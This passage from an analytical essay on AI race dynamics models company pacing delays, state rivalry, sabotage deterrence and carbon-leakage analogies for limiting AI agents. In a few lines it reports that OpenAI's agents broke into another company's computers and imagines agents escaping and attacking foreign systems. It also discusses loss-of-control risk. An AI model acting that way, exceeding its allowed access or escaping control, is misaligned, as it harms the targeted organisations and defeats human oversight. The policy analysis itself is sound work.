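| OpenAI | Full access to Astra's hacking skills | Release | Until tests with a small group satisfy the company |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Research speed | From September 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Permanently, with a successor in November |
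| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Research speed | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of new models in capability research | Research speed | 14 days for each model |

None of these measures requires a customer's agent to seek approval more often. In August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which lets the agent seek approval less often. Both companies have delayed more capable agents but have mostly let customers decide how closely to supervise the agents they already have.

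### How customers and investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on November 30, the day it announced its delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but closed that day at $106.45, the highest close since the company's stock market debut that month. Radar Digital names two other causes for the rise, a recovery in technology shares and Anthropic's inclusion in stock indexes that many funds follow.

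That reaction would be hard to interpret even without the other news. In Gan's contest between three equal companies, arriving six weeks late lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. If the prize is half of what the company has at stake, the delay costs it about 3% of its value, before counting any gain in safety. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in a share price that moves 16% in a day.

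Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down worried some startups that build on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A startup that has planned its product around next year's model has reason to worry if that model may be late. Worried customers may not leave, however, and those who want to would need a supplier that is not slowing down.

Any sales Anthropic loses to the delay would also come well into 2027, because it would not have begun pretraining its next model until November. Rivals' responses will take time too, since a competitor that decides to exploit the delay needs months to train something better. And because OpenAI and Anthropic held back within about four months of each other, their experience does not show what happens to a company that stops while all its strongest rivals continue. The best available comparison is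 still Google, which held back only until a rival moved.

### Whether caution attracts imitators

Amodei thinks that competition can also reward restraint, an effect he calls a *race to the top*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how it works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

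In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, if deploying agents also drove away customers and staff worth more than the $2 million it gains, each insurer would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. That restraint could last because it would serve each insurer's own interest.

Most of the evidence that one developer's caution spreads to its rivals comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the claim. The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account, but that practice is easy to copy. A company would give up months of research to please recruits only if they valued caution very highly. Customers do not consistently reward caution, since some switch off all of Claude Code's permission checks.

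Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to go faster, while the safety practices it spreads are still far from adequate. Anthropic could also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, though with less influence. Mowshowitz adds that some applicants may praise a practice only to get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

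Critics also complain that calls to slow down protect the companies already ahead. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. According to 苏, critics similarly accused OpenAI of using shared limits to gain time for itself.

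The rules Anthropic proposed in its June framework would exempt small start-ups. They apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objects that the computing threshold could burden small developers. That threshold alone would cover more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, but small ones would still fail the revenue and spending test. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare young companies that are not working at the frontier.

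The charge is harder to dismiss in the case of large rivals that are slightly behind. Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals mainly to developers that already have an advantage. But how far a rule protects the leader depends on what it limits. A ban on training more capable models would stop followers from overtaking the leader. A required delay before developers can use new models in research would probably hurt the leader most, because it has the most to gain from using its own best model, while followers a few months behind could keep catching up by copying.

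## States, first-mover advantage and shared catastrophe

A government can bind its own companies to a common rule, and its courts can make an insurer compensate a rival for breaking a contract. Nobody can bind the United States and China in this way, and no court can penalise a great power for breaking a promise about AI. The two powers can also spy on each other, sabotage each other's data centres or threaten war.

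States may also be competing for a more lasting prize than companies are. An insurer that wins customers this year can lose them next year. But some writers expect the first state to build *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work, to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the power to get its way against every rival indefinitely. Most models of rivalry between states concern the race to build such a system, so restraint in these models means pausing development, not limiting what agents may do.

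### Promises that a winner could break

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that the advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that thinks it is possible might attack before the leading state gains it.

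A penalty that matters to a state today, such as a damaged reputation, may mean little once it has overwhelming power. The people who made a promise may also lose office, or change their minds when dominance comes within reach. Repeated dealings can restrain two insurers, but they offer little protection here because the losing state may never get a chance to retaliate.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the promise if the rival is unsure whether the advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. The promise then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough that starting a war looks worse than waiting.

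### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses and still wins has a perfectly safe system. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI experts. Four other quantities matter:

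- Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability.
- σ is technological uncertainty, which blurs the effect of that advantage.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, which both states bear.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in relative position. A higher σ moves both states' chances of winning towards 50%, so it makes a lead less decisive. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but that uncertainty would lower both states' chances.

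Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time. It has a 69% chance of winning safely and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.69 − 0.12*C*. Racing alone is therefore worse than both pausing once *C* exceeds about 1.6.

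| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Lone racer | Both pause | Both race | Lone pauser | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

The stag hunt arises because a state adds less danger by racing when its rival is already racing. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12.3% if the rival pauses, but only from 12.3% to 15% if the rival races. When the rival races, racing also raises the state's chance of a safe win from 18% to 43%. At a *C* of 3, each state should pause if it is at least 48% sure that the other will. If the rival is certain to race, pausing makes sense only if *C* exceeds 8.9.

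Both thresholds fall if the contest is less decisive or the winner gains less.

| Two level states | Mutual pause is stable if *C* exceeds | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A large lead can make the leader pause while its rival still races. With the settings in the first row, a state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 95% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader then does best to pause, whatever *C* is and whatever its rival does. The state behind still races if *C* is below 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

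The model probably makes a moratorium look too attractive to the leading state. When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, so the leader keeps its 95% chance of the prize. A real ban would remove that prize. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out repeated decisions, additional states and the option of developing AI more carefully without stopping.

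States act on the *C* they perceive. An official who thinks a rival's total victory would be as bad as human extinction has a *C* of zero and will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see the danger as greater since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

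### Why shared ruin may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter it. Each of two states can deploy a system worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise a disaster costs each state *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the prize. The two payoffs are:

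- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Following: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 80%, *D* is 10 and the second state gets nothing. A state will deploy once the system is worth 1.25, even though it expects a loss from deploying until the system is worth 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. At a value of 2.5, a state loses 1 on average by deploying first and 2 by letting its rival do so. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the state would still deploy at 1.25, and the suicide region would extend to 26.25.

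Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first may avoid war altogether. It therefore has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a state in this example thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% likely, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 1. That covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy a system of any positive value.

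Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 1 or 2. A state that could count on its rival to wait would wait too. In Roussel and colleagues' example, pausing against a racing rival reduces the risk by 2.7 points, whereas in Tan's model waiting does not reduce it. In both models, then, a state gains little safety by holding back alone, but Tan excludes the possibility that both hold back.

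Guaranteeing the second state 40% of the prize would eliminate the suicide region in this example. However, the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming dominant, and Patell and Guest's two problems also apply to that promise. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race only while both states are far from deployment. A state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

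### The case for racing and the case against it

Supporters of racing treat the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger argument that year. He said a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety, while a country only just ahead could not.

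Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan requires China to accept defeat without attacking first, and a US government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against it. The first superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other states to respond. At that speed, its builders would also have very little time to learn how to control it. A rival that anticipated the project would have reason to bomb or sabotage it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge could also dominate their own country.

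Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. They give a state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description of the game. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

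Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the supporters' payoffs and revise them.

| | Racing alone | Neither races | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say that racing is no longer dominant in the last row. It is still never worse than holding back, though, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Their case therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a state that was more than 50% sure its rival would hold back would do the same.

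Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that if one state races, the other becomes more likely to. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Rendall and colleagues add that it is not clear China has tried to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans have promoted much of the talk of a race. The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, which would be odd in a secret national race, but Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

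### How control and a lasting lead decide the argument

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

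It would hold back if the risk of losing control were 30%, or if that risk were 10% and leads were less likely to last. Suppose China had a 90% chance of controlling its system, and its lead then had a one in four chance of becoming lasting dominance. Holding back would carry a 6.5% chance of either disaster, with 2 percentage points from loss of control and 4.5 from Chinese dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect leads to fade. A state may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and those rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. Models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by a few months, which supports this view. The best argument for racing is that AI now speeds up AI research, so a lead of a few months may soon mean a much larger difference in ability. But faster research leaves less time to learn how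 to control each new system. Because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, a 10% risk of losing control of a far more capable system seems too low.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject both a voluntary moratorium and a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect a moratorium to fail because militaries want the abilities it would ban, and because neither side could verify that the other was complying. They argue that a Manhattan Project would be visible to satellites, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

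Instead, they expect each state to disable any rival project that threatens its survival. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb it. To keep this standoff stable, they propose that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless one.

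Sabotage deters racing only if it leaves the racer worse off than a mutual pause would. Otherwise, the racer loses nothing by trying. In Roussel and colleagues' example with a *C* of 1, racing alone is worth 0.57 and a mutual pause 0.50. If the rival's sabotage succeeds half the time, each success must leave the racer 0.07 worse off than a mutual pause would. If it succeeds one time in ten, the difference must be 0.65, which is more than the mutual pause is worth.

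Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but think one might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that researchers could still find better methods after attacks on data centres, so progress would resume with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept that objection because they see the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections, not as a permanent solution.

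A more serious difficulty is telling which projects to attack. Katzke and Futerman likewise expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But companies now sell the same kinds of models they use to speed up their own research, and often run both in the same data centres. An inspector or a spy would have to learn what each model was doing, and a mistaken attack could shut down software that hospitals and banks use.

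### Limiting agents at home

A state could restrict agents in ordinary business without pausing research. For example, it might require a person to approve every refusal of an insurance claim while still letting AI companies use agents to run experiments. Policyholders would be safer, but the risks of the race would hardly change. AI companies would also earn less from agents at home, which could leave them less money for research unless they sold more abroad or the government replaced the lost revenue.

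A limit on agents inside laboratories would reduce those risks more directly, but it would also slow research. The slowdown would grow as agents do more of the work, and Anthropic's models already lead about a quarter of the company's research and development. Armed forces face similar pressure to automate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a military without automated systems to be outmatched, and they expect governments to hand control to these systems through many small decisions that each seem sensible.

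China has limited some uses of AI at home while supporting its wider use. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba disabled custom agents in their chatbot apps in July 2026, before new rules on humanlike AI took effect. The rules cover services that offer lasting emotional interaction and exempt customer service bots and workplace assistants (China Money Network, *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns*, 2026). They therefore restrict AI companions more than autonomous agents, and a Chinese insurer could still let an agent answer its customers.

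Other Chinese measures aim to make agents safer so that more firms will use them. A national standard from June gives agents digital identities, partly to encourage businesses to adopt agents (Cao, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, 2026). In September the government issued a safety framework that covers risks from agents (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Two months later, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents. Its eight measures include stronger security and faster deployment in industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

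American policy is also mixed. Trump insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House Accord relies on voluntary standards. Yet his government has repeatedly loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government is not racing consistently.

In September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to a communication channel for AI incidents too. The channel would not slow either side, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a company's agents escaped and attacked computers in the other country, the company's government could explain that it had not ordered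 the attack.

On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

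The promise requires the least sacrifice where restraint is already in each state's interest. A president gives up little by insisting on approving a nuclear launch, though Rendall and colleagues warn that automating that decision might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Requiring human approval is a much greater disadvantage in drone combat or cyber defence, where a few seconds can matter. "Involved" could also mean very little there, because an officer who approves a drone swarm's mission in the morning is involved in it even if nobody reviews the targets the drones choose that afternoon.

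## What carbon leakage and border charges suggest

If one country limits AI agents and others do not, it faces a problem that economists have long studied in climate policy. If the European Union makes its steelmakers pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, customers can buy steel from places where emitting is free. European steelmakers then lose business, and some of the pollution moves abroad.

Economists use *leakage* to mean the part of a restricted activity that moves to unrestricted places instead of ending. The *leakage rate* is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If Europe cuts 100 million tonnes and its policy causes 14 million tonnes of extra emissions elsewhere, the rate is 14%, and the world still emits 86 million tonnes less. In theory, the rate can exceed 100% if production moves to much dirtier factories.

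### Why emissions move, and how much

Sales usually move first, as foreign producers with no carbon cost undercut domestic ones. Investment follows more slowly, as companies keep their old furnaces running but build the next ones abroad. Emissions can also rise abroad without any factory losing a customer, because when Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

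*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 forecasts from 25 modelling studies. Without a charge on imports, the leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25% and averaged 14%. A *border carbon adjustment*, which charges imports for the carbon released in making them, lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points when other assumptions stayed the same.

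Their statistical model gives the following rates for a 20% cut in emissions. The strict charge covers all sectors, is based on foreign producers' own emissions and refunds the carbon cost of exports.

| Who cuts emissions | No border charge | Strict border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17% | 0% |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | 12% | −4% |
| The same countries and China | 10% | −7% |

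The margins of error are 10 to 24 points either way, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. Larger coalitions leak less because production can move to fewer places. Without a border charge, heavy industry would lose about 2% of its output in models of the whole economy and 8% to 15% in models of single industries.

### Why Europe saw less leakage than the models forecast

The EU began its Emissions Trading System in 2005. The EU limits the total number of allowances, which companies can trade, and companies must hand over one for each tonne they emit. Emissions under the system have since fallen by about 47%, according to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026).

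Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for signs that this reduction had raised emissions in other countries. They compared the regional emissions of 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which were subject to the system. They found no evidence that emissions had moved out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies. Multinationals provide a demanding test because they already have sites abroad to which they can shift production. Branger and Quirion also report that earlier studies of actual emissions found no leakage.

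One likely reason is that polluting remained cheap, because the EU issued too many allowances at first and their price crashed. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage.

The EU also gave many allowances away. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an allowance costs €75. A steelmaker that had to buy both allowances would pay €150. If it receives 1.8 of them free, it pays €15. It still gains €75 for each tonne of emissions it cuts, because it can buy fewer allowances or sell spare ones, provided that the cut doesn't reduce its free allocation. Free allowances protect a company from foreign rivals while leaving it a reason to pollute less. They also make it hard to know how much industry would have left the EU without them.

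Some leakage may also have gone undetected. A comparison of companies cannot detect the extra fuel that people and firms around the world use when its price falls. A study of shifts within multinationals can miss sales that go to entirely foreign rivals. Eight years is also short compared with the operating life of a steelworks. The European record is good evidence that a small cost disadvantage does not quickly drive industry away, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a large one.

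### How the EU charges imports

The EU created its *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (CBAM) to replace free allowances as protection against foreign competition, as Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM*. The charge has applied to imports since January 1, 2026, and works as follows:

1. The importer checks whether the charge covers its goods. S&P Global lists iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity.
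2. It calculates the *embedded emissions*, the greenhouse gases released in making the goods. If it has no verified figures from the producer, it must use a default value for that product and country, plus a mark-up (Luxembourg's environment portal's *CBAM certificates and price*).
3. It makes a deduction for the free allowances that EU producers still receive, and another for any carbon price already paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the EU published detailed rules for the second deduction in November and that they recognise Turkey's carbon market.
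4. It buys a certificate for each remaining tonne. The price follows EU allowance auctions and was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second, according to Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026).
5. It declares its 2026 imports and hands over the certificates by September 30, 2027. Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* puts the penalty at €100 for each tonne without a certificate, adjusted for inflation.

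In a simplified example, certificates cost €75 per tonne of emissions, so an importer would pay €150 for a tonne of steel with 2 tonnes of embedded emissions. If European rivals receive free allowances for 1.2 tonnes, the bill falls to €60. If the producer has also paid €20 in carbon charges at home, it falls to €40. But if the producer refuses to share its data and a default value of 2.6 tonnes is used instead, the importer pays €45 more. A producer with emissions below the default therefore has a reason to let inspectors in.

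No importer has yet had to hand over certificates, so it is too early to tell how much leakage the charge prevents. The charge also has a gap if the EU applies it to imported steel but not to imported machines made of steel, because manufacturers then have a reason to make the machines abroad. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the scheme (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The deal would add 417 such products from 2028 and an "emergency brake" for price spikes (Silva, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, 2026). In Branger and Quirion's analysis, covering all sectors reduced leakage more than any other design choice, by about 11 points.

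A charge on imports also doesn't help a European steelmaker competing in Brazil, unless the EU refunds the carbon cost of the steel it exports. And it can't stop other countries from burning the fuel that Europe no longer buys.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He found that without sanctions on outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. Small trade penalties could hold together a large coalition that cut them much more.

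Members of his club agree on a carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however clean or dirty the goods are. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that in his modelling a 3% tariff gave outsiders a strong incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. CBAM tries to equalise the cost of carbon for each product, while the club's tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining. To apply the tariff, administrators need to know only which countries are members.

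Suppose a country sells $100 billion of goods a year to club members. A 3% tariff costs it up to $3 billion, so it gains by joining if the carbon price would cost it $2 billion. If it sells them only $10 billion, the tariff costs at most $0.3 billion, and it stays out. The club therefore needs some first members with large markets. The tariffs also raise prices inside the club, and outsiders may retaliate with their own.

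### What would move if one country limited agents

Suppose a country requires human review of every insurance claim. AI agents working for its insurers then decide a million fewer claims a year on their own, while those working for foreign insurers decide 200,000 more, so the leakage rate is 20%. Some customers may have switched to foreign insurers, or a domestic insurer may have moved its claims desk to a subsidiary abroad.

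Software can move much faster than a steelworks, so Europe's experience with carbon is only weak reassurance that limits on agents won't drive work abroad. The risk also depends on how much money agents save and whether the work can be done from another country. In the earlier examples, human review cost an insurer about 54 cents per $100 of premiums, and insurers usually need a local licence. Agents saved a translation agency $30 per $100 of revenue, and a translator can deliver by email from anywhere. A limit on agents might therefore barely affect the insurer but drive most of the translation work abroad.

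Computing power could cause leakage as fuel does. If firms in one country use fewer agents, more chips are available to everyone else, at least until manufacturers cut production. But AI developers depend on customers to pay for research, so lower demand could slow progress everywhere, which would make leakage negative. In Gan's model of three AI companies, when one cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to almost nothing, each of the others cut its own from 50% to 35%. That is a leakage rate of about −60%, though under other assumptions the rivals would speed up.

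Agents' decisions also differ from carbon emissions in whom they harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, while a wrongly refused insurance claim harms the policyholder, wherever the agent runs. A country can therefore protect its residents by regulating the services sold to them, even if agents decide everyone else's claims. This doesn't work for a shared hazard, such as agents that could bring down a worldwide payment network. With 20% leakage, the total danger would rise if each decision that moved abroad became more than five times as risky.

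### Putting a price on imported autonomy

An equivalent of CBAM would charge a foreign service for the decisions that agents made without human review while producing it. The first obstacle is choosing a unit to measure. Decisions are not interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are, since paying a $900 repair bill and refusing a $90,000 injury claim would each count as one. A supplier could also lower its count by treating forty steps as one decision.

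Even taxing AI in general is difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a member of the European Parliament who wanted a Europe-wide AI tax but was unsure how to design one. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that firms could relabel their systems or make small changes to escape almost any technical definition. One option they discuss is taxing things that are easier to observe, such as electricity or payments for AI services.

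Those quantities do not measure autonomy. A system that drafts a letter for a claims handler may use as much computing as one that also sends the letter on its own, so a tax on computing would discourage tool-like AI too. To assess autonomy, inspectors would need records of who approved what, and those approvals could be false or careless, as they could when verifying any limit on autonomy.

CBAM's default values would transfer better to AI agents. An importing country could assume that nobody had reviewed any of a foreign supplier's decisions unless an auditor confirmed otherwise. Suppliers that did employ reviewers would then have a reason to open their records.

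Setting the charge would also be a problem. The CBAM charge is based on the price of allowances at EU auctions, but a legal duty to review claims has no market price. On the earlier figures, a charge that equalised costs would be $7 for an unreviewed repair claim and $30 per $100 of translation work. Officials would have to set a different rate for each service and revise it as agents improved.

Imported steel also passes through customs, while a decision on an insurance claim arrives as data, often inside a company's own network. A domestic insurer may sell the policy under its own name while agents abroad do the work. A government could collect the charge from the buyer or seller, as many already do with taxes on digital services, but it would first have to know about the foreign work. It might also face American retaliation. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, lists digital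 services taxes and customs duties on electronic transmissions among the US government's main concerns about foreign digital policy.

A scheme modeled on free allowances would need no border charge. A government could charge domestic insurers $7 for each unreviewed claim and return the money to them in proportion to all the claims they handle. If the industry reviewed 60% of claims, the refund would be $2.80 per claim, and the average insurer would get back what it paid. Each insurer would still save $7 by reviewing one more claim. The refund would reduce insurers' disadvantage against foreign rivals but not remove it, because they would still have to pay their reviewers.

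### Conditions instead of charges

A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. A foreign insurer would then have to provide human review or stay out, whereas under a charge it could pay and carry on without review. With a condition, officials do not have to put a price on autonomy, and companies cannot treat a payment as permission to cause harm, a danger that Faivre and Cen see in taxes.

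The EU AI Act takes this approach. It applies its strictest duties to *high-risk* systems, which include those that price life insurance or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. In general, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so an insurer could use a low oversight level and still comply if its staff could monitor the system and step in. A system that handles the driver's $900 repair claim would probably not count as high-risk.

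The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people or firms in the EU use their systems' output. If a European life insurer hires a company in India to price its policies with AI, that company cannot avoid the Act's duties by keeping its computers in India. But if a shoe factory abroad lets agents run its production and ships the shoes to Europe, the Act probably does not apply, because the shoes are not the AI system's output. CBAM charges, by contrast, depend on how producers made the goods. The Act can therefore limit leakage in decisions about people in Europe but does little to limit the use of autonomous agents in foreign production.

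The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation making the change took effect on July 27, 2026. It is therefore not yet known how foreign suppliers will respond.

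A developer will comply if access to the market is worth more than the cost. If human oversight costs $10 million a year, a developer that earns $50 million in Europe will provide it, while one that earns $5 million will leave. A developer that builds an override button for Europe may offer it everywhere, because maintaining two versions is extra work. But each extra decision takes more of human reviewers' time, so the developer has a reason to employ them only where the law requires it. The ability to oversee agents may therefore spread further than actual oversight.

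Conditions also leave exporters exposed, because a European insurer that must follow the rules when it serves customers abroad may face rivals there that do not. Foreign governments may also object. Brookings' *Trump's tech tariffs* quotes a presidential complaint about foreign "extraterritorial authority" over American companies, and replies that American exports have always had to meet local rules.

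### Proposals for AI

No prominent proposal would charge more for imports that had less human review, though several contain parts of the idea. Some would tax computing bought from foreign data centres more heavily than domestic computing. Their main purpose is to build up a local industry, and they would tax a closely supervised system the same as an autonomous agent.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on *tokens*, the pieces of text that language models process. A government would collect it where customers use the AI rather than where the computers are, so companies could not avoid it by moving a data centre. Cloud companies would check the token counts, because AI companies could misreport them. But the tax is meant to raise revenue and reduce inequality, and it would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, which probably includes an insurer's claims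 agent. Irwin and colleagues also leave open how to tax firms that run models on their own computers.

Christoph borrows from carbon markets more directly. He proposes permits that would limit the computing power available for training the most advanced models, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. He warns that "compute is not harm". He does not propose a border charge to discourage developers from training elsewhere.

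In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose the closest parallel to a climate club. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries would ban imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. A country might have to enforce these bans to stay certified, so punishing outsiders would not require a new political decision each time. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later, but warn that the arrangement could weaken if a few large markets left.

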